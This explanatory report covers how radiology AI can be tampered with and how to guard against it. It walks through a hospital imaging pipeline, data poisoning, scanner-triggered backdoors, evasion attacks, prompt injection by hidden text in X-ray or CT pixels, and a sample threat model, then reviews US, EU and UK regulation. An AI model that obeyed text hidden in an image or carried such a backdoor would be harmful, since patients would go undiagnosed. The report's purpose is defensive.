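# Protecting radiology AI from tampering: safeguards from training data to clinical use

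## How radiology AI works in a hospital and how it can be tampered with

Radiology AI is software that analyses medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and returns a suspected finding, a measurement, a priority for the case or a draft report. Hospitals use it to look for fractures, brain bleeds, strokes and lung nodules, often before a radiologist has opened the images. Most current products contain a neural network, a program that has learned from many labelled examples which patterns of pixels go with which diagnosis.

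Tampering is the deliberate alteration of a radiology AI system's training data, software, inputs or outputs so that it gives wrong results. Ordinary error and drift, a change in performance caused by new patients, scanners or practices, are unintentional. Radiologists may not be able to tell which of these caused a mistake, such as a missed nodule, because the screen doesn't show why the software made it.

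### From the scanner to the report

When an emergency department takes a chest X-ray, four systems handle it. The scanner produces the image. The radiology information system (RIS) holds the request and the list of cases waiting for a report. The picture archiving and communication system (PACS) stores the image and supplies it to radiologists and AI tools. The AI platform, usually a separate system, runs one or more AI products. The consultation draft of the Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)* sets out how these systems work together in British hospitals. The College issued the final version in October 2026 to replace its 2021 edition, according to a 2026 notice under the same title from the TRFT Library and Knowledge Service.

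The radiographer takes the X-ray and marks the examination as complete on the RIS, which starts the AI analysis. The platform fetches the image from PACS in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for storing and sending medical images and their attached data. It runs the model, then sends PACS DICOM objects that outline the suspicious region. It also sends the RIS a text message in HL7, a messaging standard for hospital systems, with the name of the finding ("pleural effusion", for example) and, where needed, an alert. The RIS moves the case onto the radiologist's worklist only after another message signals that the analysis is complete. The radiologist can sort the worklist by AI finding. The radiologist reads the image, issues the report and is legally responsible for it, with or without AI.

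An attacker who controls the scanner, or the software that reconstructs its images, can alter an image before any other system holds a copy. This requires physical or service access to the machine, or a way into its manufacturer's updates. The harm could be wide because every later copy carries the change, including the one the radiologist sees. In digital pathology, tampering could happen even before the slide is scanned. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* lists slide holders and coverslips among the places where someone could tamper.

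The image then crosses the hospital network. To tamper with it there, an attacker needs access to that network or an account with rights to move images, which may be easier to get than it sounds. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence*, note that HL7 has no encryption of its own and relies on lower layers of the network to supply it. They also describe "flat" networks, on which any device can reach any other with few controls in between. On such a network, one compromised workstation might give an attacker all the access needed.

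With that access, an attacker could tamper with the image in two ways. One is to falsify it for human readers as well as the AI. The attacker could alter a real image so that it shows a different diagnosis, for example by erasing a nodule from a CT scan, or file a synthetic image under a real patient's name, such as a generated X-ray of a fracture that never happened. Researchers showed in 2019 that deep learning could add or remove signs of disease in three-dimensional scans, and that malware could make such changes to DICOM files. Even an AI that works perfectly may then give a misleading result, because the image it reads is false.

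An evasion attack changes an input image, often in a way people can't see, so that a trained model answers wrongly. For example, the model might return "no finding" for an X-ray in which a radiologist sees fluid around the lung. The attacker usually also needs some knowledge of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows its full internal workings, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the answers. The pathology study concerns universal perturbations, fixed patterns that work across many images, which an attacker could insert during transmission or storage without a new calculation for each patient.

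The harm from an evasion attack depends on what the hospital lets the AI decide. If a radiologist reads every case, a false "no finding" moves the case down the queue and perhaps leads the radiologist to read it less carefully. If the AI's result can close a case without a radiologist's review, the patient's disease goes undiagnosed.

Models that handle both text and images add another route for tampering. AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*, a report from the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, describes a warning from Renato Cuocolo, a radiologist at the University of Salerno, that a model may treat text hidden in the pixels of an X-ray as a command to leave out a nodule. Behrends, in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, gives the example of an abdominal CT with hidden text telling the model to ignore the pathology and call the organ healthy. Report-writing models can also be evaded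 through the image alone, which *No Evidence of Disease* examines on chest CT. The College's draft accepts that language models can write reports but requires a radiologist to verify them.

Finally, an attacker can alter the results on their way back without touching the image or the model. For example, if the platform detects a brain haemorrhage and sends an alert, someone with write access to the link between the platform and the RIS could delete it, and the case would drop from the top of the worklist into the routine queue. Blocking the "analysis complete" message could be worse, since the case might not reach the worklist at all. These attacks require no knowledge of machine learning. However, if the attacker changes only one of the two routes, they leave a trace, because the marks in PACS won't match the text in the RIS.

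### How the model was trained and delivered

The chest X-ray model had a history before it reached the hospital, and tampering can start there. Its developers gathered images, attached labels to them and trained the network until its outputs matched the labels. Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Someone with write access to the labels might, for instance, mark X-rays with early tumours as normal, and the model would learn to pass over early tumours. Kelly and colleagues warn that machine learning systems often cannot distinguish valid from manipulated training data, and that corrupted labels may come to light only when someone evaluates the finished algorithm. The attacker needs access to the dataset or to the people and firms that prepare it, and never has to go near the hospitals where patients will suffer the consequences.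 (How many examples an attacker must change is a separate matter, and it decides how practical poisoning is.)

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In Cuocolo's example, the model works perfectly in 99% of cases, but a specific patient ID, scanner tag or noise pattern makes it insert or hide a tumour. Crude poisoning lowers accuracy, so ordinary tests may catch it, but a backdoored model can pass those tests because the test images lack the trigger. Cuocolo told the congress that a poisoned model can't be patched and has to be retrained.

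An attacker could also tamper with the software during delivery. With access to the developer's build system, the update server or the AI platform, they could replace the approved model file or a component it depends on. The hospital would still see the same product name and screens. One platform company may host many AI tools and install their upgrades, according to the Royal College's draft, so a single intrusion there could reach several products and hospitals. AI developers also build on open-source libraries, and Kelly and colleagues observe that it can be hard even to identify every module in use, which leaves vulnerabilities that nobody is looking for.

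*Special Report Highlights LLM Cybersecurity Threats in Radiology*, from the Radiological Society of North America, separates vulnerabilities inherent in the AI, such as poisoned training data, from those in the systems around it. The report concerns language models, but the distinction also applies to other radiology AI and is useful for deciding who should handle each threat. Swapped files and rewritten result messages are largely problems for conventional IT security, for which hospitals already have staff and tools. Evasion, poisoning and backdoors exploit the way models learn, and a well-run firewall only partly protects against them.

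### Why anyone would do it

Samuel Finlayson of Harvard Medical School and colleagues argued early on that bad actors have both the opportunity and the incentive to attack medical imaging AI, as Ridley reported in *Is artificial intelligence vulnerable to cyberattacks?*. They and others see the incentive as mostly financial. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* notes that algorithms may come to govern or assist decisions on reimbursement and insurance, in which case a manipulated scan could justify an unnecessary treatment. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* lists insurance fraud and favourable clinical trial results as motives. For example, the sponsor of a drug meant to shrink tumours would gain from software that measures them as smaller than they are.

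Other proposed motives are litigation and sabotage. Cuocolo warned the European congress in early March 2026 that realistic fake evidence placed in PACS could lead to legal disputes over fraud, AuntMinnieEurope reported. Later that month, Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, lead author of a study of synthetic X-rays, said that a fabricated fracture could be used in a lawsuit and that hackers could inject synthetic images into a hospital's network to cause clinical chaos (RSNA, *Alarming New Study*, 2026). In that study, radiologists who knew that fakes were present told them from real X-rays with 75% accuracy on average. Extortion is also possible. Criminals already lock hospital systems and demand payment, and they could put similar pressure on a hospital by claiming that some of its stored scans are fake.

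These motives are not equally convincing. A fraudster who wants an insurer's money has easier methods than attacking a neural network, such as automated phone calls. A vice president of the voice-security firm Pindrop told TribLive that some customers had received 15,000 bot calls in a couple of months. The litigation scenario looks more practical than most, since a claimant could give a lawyer a fabricated X-ray without hacking anything. Sabotage and skewing trials require inside access or considerable skill, though the people with that access may also be the ones who stand to gain.

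### What has happened so far

As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of tampering with an AI system in clinical radiology. Kelly and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no attack of the kind shown in the 2019 CT demonstration had occurred. *Radiology vs. ransomware* (Keen, September 2026) quotes Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, as saying that no published data exist on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically. Chen added that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to assess without the data.

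Attacks on healthcare are well documented. Keen cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at healthcare organisations in 2025, and at least 289 cybersecurity incidents at EU healthcare providers in 2024. A hack of one imaging provider, Triad Radiology, affected more than 11,000 patients in mid-2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Cybersecurity* page. These cases of theft and locked systems show that intruders get into the networks that carry images and AI results, but they provide no evidence that any intruder has changed a diagnosis.

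AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, an unsigned web page, describes a "confirmed" evasion attack in 2026 on chest X-ray software at an NHS trust in the east of England, but it is too unreliable to cite as a real incident. It names neither the trust nor the vendor, and no known regulator's notice or news report supports it. Its details are also hard to reconcile. The attack supposedly aimed for confident negative results, which would push the model's scores towards zero, yet the vendor supposedly noticed an excess of scores in the middle of the range.

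Laboratory work can also be mistaken for a real incident when others retell it. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry on Tordjman's study, *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026), although the study was an experiment in which no patient was harmed. Behrends discusses the hidden text in the CT image, which was a research demonstration, alongside a real attack in which a phishing email left a health service working with pen and paper for months.

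The absence of confirmed cases should arguably give hospitals some comfort, since criminals have had years of opportunity and have apparently preferred ransomware, which makes money. But an evasion attack leaves a normal-looking image and an ordinary-looking error, and the AI platform deletes its copy of the image after analysis, so there may be nothing left to examine unless the hospital or vendor has kept a record. A poisoned model in use at ten hospitals might produce a few odd misses at each. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* considers whether anyone could detect such a pattern where privacy rules prevent hospitals from freely linking patient records. The absence of confirmed cases therefore suggests that crude, large-scale tampering is not happening, but it is only weak evidence against rare or careful attacks.

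### Hardening the model and its limits

The most direct response to tampering is to build a model that is hard to fool. *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* (Dietrich, Gong and Patlas, 2025), a review of attacks and defences, groups the technical methods into defences at the input, changes to training and certified robustness.

Input filtering cleans or screens the image before the model receives it. Smoothing and compression remove the fine-grained noise that many evasion attacks add, and a second model can also check for suspicious images and reject them. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model, adds the altered images to the training set with their correct labels, and retrains the model so that it learns to disregard that sort of change. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that the model's answer for a given image *x* stays the same for every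 change no larger than a chosen limit *ε*. If the limit is two grey levels per pixel, the guarantee does not cover a change of three, or one that shifts the picture in some way the limit does not measure.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, August 2026) gives an idea of how far hardening gets in practice. The study tested four attacks on chest X-ray classifiers built on three common network designs, DenseNet, ResNet and EfficientNet. The classifiers' tasks were detecting atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung) and labelling 15 chest diseases at once. Three of the attacks were established ones that change pixels directly. The fourth, which was new, passes the X-ray through a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and adjusts the generator's text input until the resulting picture defeats the classifier while still resembling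 the original. The attacker needs full access to the classifier's internals.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. A perfect classifier scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5. On the 15-disease task, the three classifiers scored between 0.78 and 0.83 on clean images and between 0.44 and 0.49 under the diffusion attack, slightly worse than chance. For atelectasis, the range fell from 0.68–0.79 to 0.39–0.56. ResNet was the most robust classifier for atelectasis, and the older attacks barely changed its score.

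Pal and colleagues then tried two filters and two levels of adversarial training. The figures below are for EfficientNet on the 15-disease task. The last column shows how much of the 0.355 drop caused by the diffusion attack each defence recovered, as a share of that drop.

| Condition | AUROC | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no attack | 0.799 | – |
| Diffusion attack, no defence | 0.444 | 0% |
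| Gaussian smoothing | 0.458 | 4% |
| JPEG compression | 0.465 | 6% |
| Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | 0.494 | 14% |
| Adversarial training, 75% attacked images | 0.536 | 26% |

The best defence recovered about a quarter of the loss, leaving the classifier slightly better than chance. It did not restore the model's performance under the older attacks either, where the highest score with any defence was 0.599.

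Several limitations weaken the headline numbers. A single clinician checked whether the altered images still showed the same disease, and found that 95.9% of the atelectasis images did but only 73.8% of the 15-disease images. The attack may therefore have changed the apparent disease in roughly a quarter of the 15-disease images, and in those cases a changed classifier output would not be an error. The researchers also kept successful attacks for evaluation, which may make the method look more effective than it is, and they did not test whether the images would fool a model whose internals the attacker could not see. The classifiers were research models with modest accuracy, and the defences did not include certified robustness.

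The finding that adversarial training failed to restore performance mostly holds despite these doubts. It also failed against the three older attacks, which do not regenerate the image, so there is much less reason to suspect that they changed the disease shown. A manufacturer that presents adversarial training as a solution to evasion should have to show much better results than these on its own product.

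Even a perfectly hardened model would leave most of the pipeline exposed. If someone erased a nodule from a scan, the model would report "no nodule". Hardening also could not stop someone from rewriting a message before it reaches the RIS or replacing the model with another file. Hospitals that buy a finished product generally have to rely on the manufacturer to harden it, though they can ask for this.

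### Safeguards across the life of the product

This is a reason for protection around the model as well as inside it. Dietrich and colleagues consider lifecycle safeguards alongside technical defences, and list both in their highlights as priorities for future work. Neuroradiologist Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli made a similar argument about language models at the European Congress of Radiology, cautioning that breaches can occur in training, at initial deployment or in daily use (Hall, 2026).

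A radiology AI product goes through image collection and labelling, training, delivery, the hospital's first tests, everyday use, updates and, if something goes wrong, investigation. Each stage offers a check that is difficult or impossible to make later. While the developer still has the training images, it can establish their provenance, a verifiable record of where they came from and what anyone did to them. At delivery, the hospital can compare the model file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one the manufacturer published. A match rules out substitution on the way, provided the published hash is genuine. The hashes also match if the model already had a backdoor when the manufacturer released it, so this check cannot detect one, and it does not cover the images that later arrive from PACS. Much of this process starts again with each update, because a new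 version can bring new training data, new components and a new file, and the hospital can learn only a little about it from even careful tests of the old version.

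## Deciding which attacks to guard against and who is responsible

No hospital has the staff to guard equally against every attack on every AI product it uses. A threat model helps it choose which attacks to prioritize by listing in writing what someone could attack, how they could reach it, how much harm they could do, which safeguard would stop or limit them, and who has to provide that safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) that manufacturers work on a threat model throughout a product's design. It should cover the whole system around the device, including hospital networks and update servers. But a manufacturer can't know the details of each customer's network or worklist, so a hospital also needs its own threat model, which might be only a page or two long.

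The FDA also sponsored a playbook on threat modelling from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and MDIC, a medical device consortium. It sets out four basic questions, according to Citeline's *US FDA-Sponsored Cybersecurity Threat Modeling Playbook Tries To Make It Simple*. Security engineers commonly phrase them as "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", "What are we going to do about it?" and "Did we do a good job?"

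### The example hospital

A hypothetical hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 500, or about ten a week, show a pneumothorax (air that has escaped into the space around the lung). An AI detection tool on a shared platform analyses every chest X-ray. When it finds a pneumothorax, it marks the image in PACS, sends an alert and moves the case to the top of the worklist. A radiologist still reads every X-ray. Small pneumothoraces often heal without treatment, but one that puts pressure on the heart can kill quickly, so a few extra hours in the queue would matter a great deal to some patients.

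### Building the threat model

The hospital starts with its assets, the things an attacker might want to alter. These include the X-rays, the model file, the tool's settings and its results. Some are outside the hospital, such as the training data and the manufacturer's update server.

Staff then trace an X-ray's route from scanner to report and note who could change something at each step. Describing attackers by their access is usually more useful than describing them by their motive, because a fraudster and an extortionist with the same stolen password can do the same things. The FDA advises manufacturers to assume that hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can alter, drop and replay messages on them. A manufacturer that accepts this can't cite the hospital's firewall as its protection against tampering.

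The next step is to rate how likely each attack is. Safety engineers often estimate likelihood from past failures, but the FDA considers this impossible for cybersecurity incidents and recommends rating exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could make use of a weakness. This suits radiology AI, which has no confirmed attacks on record, so an estimate from history would be zero for every attack. However, nobody may want to carry out an easy attack, so motive can still help to separate two attacks that are equally easy. In the example, an attack scores 3 for ease if it takes only a stolen password, 2 if it also takes knowledge of the particular systems, and 1 if it takes access to the training data or detailed knowledge of the model.

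Harm depends largely on how long the attack goes unnoticed. A simple estimate is:

patients exposed = (500 ÷ 365) × days until someone notices × share of X-rays affected

For example, if someone deletes all the tool's alerts and nobody notices for 30 days, up to 41 patients with a pneumothorax go without an alert. They are exposed but not necessarily injured, because a radiologist still reads their X-rays. An attack scores 1 for harm if it exposes fewer than 5 patients, 2 if it exposes 5 to 50, and 3 if it exposes more than 50. Multiplying the ease score by the harm score gives a rough order of priority.

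Finally, the hospital chooses a safeguard for each attack, names an owner and writes down the risk that remains. For example, the manufacturer can help guard against a replaced model file by adding a digital signature, which is made from the file's hash and a secret key. The signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since. The hospital can verify the signature and rerun its reference set, a fixed set of images with known correct outputs. The owner should be a specific role, because if it is just "IT" or "the supplier", everyone may assume that someone else is doing the work.

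| What the attacker does | Access needed | Ease | Patients exposed (harm score) | Ease × harm | Safeguard and owner | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the tool's settings so that it flags fewer cases | Supplier's support password | 3 | 123 in 90 days (3) | 9 | Two-step login, and access only for booked work: IT security lead | A genuine support engineer who misuses the access |
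| Replaces the model file during an update | Update server or AI platform | 2 | 123 in 90 days (3) | 6 | Signed files: manufacturer. Signature check and reference set: PACS manager | A file altered before the manufacturer signed it |
| Deletes alerts on their way to the RIS | Link between platform and RIS | 2 | 41 in 30 days (2) | 4 | Daily comparison of PACS marks with RIS messages: PACS manager | An attacker who alters both |
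| Plants a backdoor that hides pneumothoraces on X-rays from one scanner | Training data | 1 | 100 in a year, if the scanner takes a fifth of the X-rays (3) | 3 | Provenance records: manufacturer. Local test with cases from every scanner: lead radiologist | Triggers that nobody thinks to test |
| Erases the pneumothorax from one patient's X-ray | Hospital network | 2 | 1 (1) | 2 | Encrypted links that verify the sender: IT security lead | An image altered inside the scanner |
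| Uses an evasion attack on one patient's X-ray | Hospital network and knowledge of the model | 1 | 1 (1) | 1 | Review of every X-ray: lead radiologist | A reader who trusts the tool's "no finding" |

The top three attacks are ordinary break-ins, and the hospital could start on the safeguards against them this month. The backdoor scores lower because it is hard to plant, but it is the attack the hospital can do least about, so the hospital needs evidence from the manufacturer before it buys. The scores don't measure how much the hospital can do about each attack, and an attack that scores 6 is not twice as bad as one that scores 3.

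The ranking depends partly on the assumed detection times. If the deleted alerts went unnoticed for 90 days instead of 30, the exposure would rise to 123 patients and the score to 6. The daily comparison would reduce the exposure to one or two patients. Because it is cheap and has such a large effect, the hospital might reasonably put it ahead of some safeguards against higher-scoring attacks.

Ransomware isn't in the table because it locks systems without changing a result, and the hospital's general security plan should already cover it. Someone senior, such as the medical director, should accept the remaining risks in writing. The threat model needs review after each update, new scanner or incident. The FDA points out that weaknesses tend to become easier to exploit as a device ages, so an ease score of 1 may rise over time.

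### What AAMI CR515 adds for machine learning

A team used to protecting ordinary software could have produced most of this table but might well have left out the backdoor and the evasion attack. AAMI CR515:2025, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices*, is meant to fill that gap. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published the report in June 2025. It covers only the threats that are unique to machine learning or that affect it differently, from data collection to maintenance, according to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*. It supplements SW96, a separate AAMI standard that gives manufacturers a method for managing security risk.

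The law firm Hogan Lovells counts 15 types of threat in the report. Examples in its *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* include poisoned data or models, evasion, altered outputs and compromised machine learning libraries. Other threats are to privacy, such as an attacker working out from a model's answers whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) has also published a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, though it is not specific to medicine.

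In *AAMI CR515:2025*, Espinosa suggests that manufacturers apply the report by expanding their list of assets to include the model, its weights (the numbers the network learned in training), its datasets and the software that runs it. They would then check each asset against the threats in CR515 and rate the results using SW96. Espinosa advises against a separate threat model for the AI because the two documents would soon become inconsistent. Espinosa's company sells this kind of work to manufacturers, but the advice is sensible, and a hospital could follow a shorter version.

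In the example hospital, this exercise would add theft of the model file. Theft does not itself change any patient's result, but an attacker with a copy of the model can prepare evasion attacks without time pressure and with full knowledge of how the model works. That would raise the ease score for evasion from 1 to 2, and it gives the hospital a reason to restrict who can copy files from the AI platform.

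CR515 is a consensus report, a faster and less formal type of document than a standard. AAMI (2026) says its committee chose this format because the threats were emerging so quickly. Eric Henry, a quality compliance adviser whom Arnett interviewed for the trade magazine *24×7*, sees a drawback to that speed. He calls the report a valuable list of considerations but says it doesn't make clear how they fit into manufacturers' existing design controls, so companies may apply them in very different ways.

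The FDA has added CR515 to its list of recognised standards, in an entry dated 22 December 2025. Manufacturers may declare conformity with it when they apply to market a device, but they don't have to. Henry told Arnett that FDA staff have copied text from recognised standards into letters about deficient applications and inspection findings, so a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore CR515 just because it is optional. For a hospital, a supplier's statement that it "considered CR515" is only a starting point. Henry suggests asking which threats the supplier modelled, what it assumed about the incoming data, and what happens if the model behaves differently after an update.

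### Binding law and guidance in the United States

Since 29 March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has been binding on manufacturers that submit a "cyber device" to the FDA for permission to market it. A cyber device can connect to the internet, has technological features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, and contains software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised. The example hospital's tool fits this definition. An older product might have reached the market before the section applied, so a hospital should ask when the manufacturer last made a submission for it.

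Under Section 524B, the manufacturer must provide a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components. Failure to maintain the required processes is a prohibited act under the same statute. Section 524B does not mention poisoning or evasion, so FDA reviewers largely decide how much assurance against them is reasonable.

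The FDA's quality management regulation is also binding and requires manufacturers to manage risk throughout a product's development. But the agency's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance contains recommendations. In FDA guidance, "should" means that something is advisable, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

In that guidance, the FDA sets out five security objectives that it intends to use in assessing devices. Authenticity, which includes integrity, means that the chest X-ray tool accepts only genuine, unaltered images and updates. Authorisation means that only approved people and systems can change settings or send results. Availability means that the tool works when clinicians need it, and confidentiality means that it protects patients' data. Secure and timely updating and patching means that the manufacturer can fix a weakness quickly without introducing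 another.

These objectives address most of the attacks in the example table, but a backdoored model could meet all five. For example, it could come from the real manufacturer, run only for authorised staff, stay available, leak nothing and accept secure updates, and still miss every pneumothorax on images from one scanner.

### The FDA's draft guidance on AI

In January 2025, the FDA addressed attacks on the model itself in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft "not for implementation". *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* gave the final version only second-tier priority. In April 2026, Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, told a conference that it still planned to issue the final version, MedTech Dive reported. The document was still a draft at the start of October 2026, when the FDA made it a top priority for the next 12 months,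 according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Manufacturers may therefore have to wait until the autumn of 2027 for the final guidance.

The draft lists seven AI risks that cyber threats can affect. The right-hand column applies them to the example hospital's tool.

| Risk in the FDA draft | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Label X-rays with a pneumothorax as normal in the training set |
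| Model inversion or stealing | Submit many X-rays and use the answers to copy the model or infer details of its training data |
| Model evasion | Alter an X-ray so that the tool misses a pneumothorax |
| Data leakage | Obtain patients' images from the training set or the live system |
| Overfitting | Make the model depend too closely on its training images, so that small changes in new ones mislead it |
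| Model bias | Manipulate the training data so that the tool misses more cases in women |
| Performance drift | Gradually change the incoming images so that the tool becomes less accurate |

Overfitting, bias and drift usually happen by accident. By listing them as security risks, the FDA highlights that someone could cause them on purpose.

The FDA's suggested controls are less convincing than the list of risks. Checking and hashing training data makes sense against poisoning. The FDA also suggests adversarial training against both poisoning and evasion, but warns that it can reduce accuracy. Adversarial training gave only limited protection to the chest X-ray classifiers that Pal and colleagues tested. The FDA also suggests watermarking against threats from forged data. It describes watermarking as a way to prove who owns a model, which would not show that the training data were sound.

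At a minimum, the FDA would expect manufacturers to explain how they used fuzz testing and penetration testing. Fuzz testing feeds the software malformed inputs to see whether it fails, and in penetration testing, hired specialists try to break in. Both are useful against ordinary attacks, but neither is designed to find a backdoor that responds to one scanner's tag in an otherwise normal file.

Although the draft has no legal force, it may already influence reviews. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning, since the draft and CR515 appeared. Some concern devices that have a USB port but no internet connection. The firm advises companies on such submissions and gives no figures, so its report suggests that questions have increased but doesn't establish by how much.

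A separate FDA discussion paper from August 2026 covers generative AI, including tools that write reports. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. The discussion paper raises the possibility that manufacturers will need to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their product as well as the product itself. That would matter for tampering because another company may control the underlying model and could change it. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*. Patients would then depend more on that monitoring to detect an attack.

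### Whether the FDA needs new powers

The argument for giving the FDA new powers is that it reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, while AI products change and can perform differently in new settings. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that the FDA identify the legal changes it needed to oversee AI devices. Congress has since asked the FDA whether it needs more authority over performance and patient safety after deployment.

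Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA states in its draft that it generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for these submissions. The manufacturer of the pneumothorax tool could therefore gain clearance without showing how it would detect that the model had started to miss cases.

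Those who think the FDA's existing powers are enough can point out that it already has ways to close this gap. It can require monitoring for a whole type of device or make monitoring a condition of approval for high-risk products. Manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and section 524B covers vulnerabilities found after sale. More rules could also delay useful products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

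The FDA's existing powers look adequate for security before sale, since it can refuse an application that offers too little assurance. The case for new powers is stronger for monitoring after sale, where the FDA often relies on manufacturers to voluntarily do more than it requires. Deregulation could weaken the FDA's powers before sale, though. The Congressional Research Service says several types of radiology AI had been under consideration for exemption from premarket notification. Section 524B applies to people who make a premarket submission, so an exempt product would apparently not have to meet its cybersecurity requirements.

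When hospitals build their own tools, no outside manufacturer shares the work. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has called on Congress to create a specific framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues against both leaving these systems unregulated and treating them as commercial devices.

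### The European Union

Two binding laws matter for imaging AI in the EU. The first, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), already applies. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to tell users what IT security measures the device needs, such as protection against unauthorised access. The MDR doesn't name poisoning or evasion. The EU's guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices, MDCG 2019-16, explains how to meet the requirements but isn't binding.

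Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model make mistakes. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when their own judgement would have been better.

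These duties don't yet apply to imaging devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI set a new date of 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education is 2 December 2027. The Act originally set August 2027 for AI in regulated products, so manufacturers of medical devices gained one year, although MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* describes the change as a postponement from August 2026. The delay was among the industry group's main requests.

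There may be an exception for tools that decide which emergency X-rays a radiologist reads first, because they could arguably count as emergency patient triage, which is on the Act's list of stand-alone systems. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* notes that the list may cover some medical devices. A manufacturer of such a triage tool should take legal advice before relying on the later date.

Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, where the high-risk duties apply directly. In March 2026, the European Parliament proposed moving the Section A products to Section B, for which only certain provisions of the Act apply directly. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the final amendment moved machinery but not medical devices. Manufacturers of imaging AI will therefore have to comply with both the AI Act and the MDR. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers the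 question settled, but it could reopen because the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR included a similar move.

The Act also generally exempts systems already on the market before the 2028 date from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A hospital that buys a tool in 2027 could still be using it years later without the protection of Article 15, but it can ask for similar commitments in the contract.

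### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024 have been in force since 16 June 2025. They require manufacturers to systematically collect and assess information about their devices in use, act on safety problems and report serious incidents to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR.

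The regulations contain no equivalent of Article 15 and don't require specific defences against poisoning or evasion, but they do cover the consequences. If the pneumothorax tool began to miss cases, the manufacturer would have to investigate whether the cause was drift, a software fault or an attack. Its surveillance depends heavily on what hospitals notice and report. The rules may change again, as the government has committed to reforming the framework for medical devices, according to Jones Day (2026).

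### How manufacturers and hospitals divide the work

In all these systems, the manufacturer has the heaviest legal duties. It controls the training data, the design and the updates, while the hospital controls the network, staff accounts and the way clinicians use the results. FDA guidance calls cybersecurity a shared responsibility, but Henry told Arnett that the agency doesn't typically inspect hospitals, so a hospital that neglects its share has little reason to expect an inspection under the device rules.

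Hospitals also have binding duties under other laws. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires them to assess risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information, and an altered X-ray is a failure of integrity. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive requires many hospitals to manage cybersecurity risks. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, hospitals must also use high-risk AI systems according to their instructions, monitor them and assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the manufacturer's duties for it.

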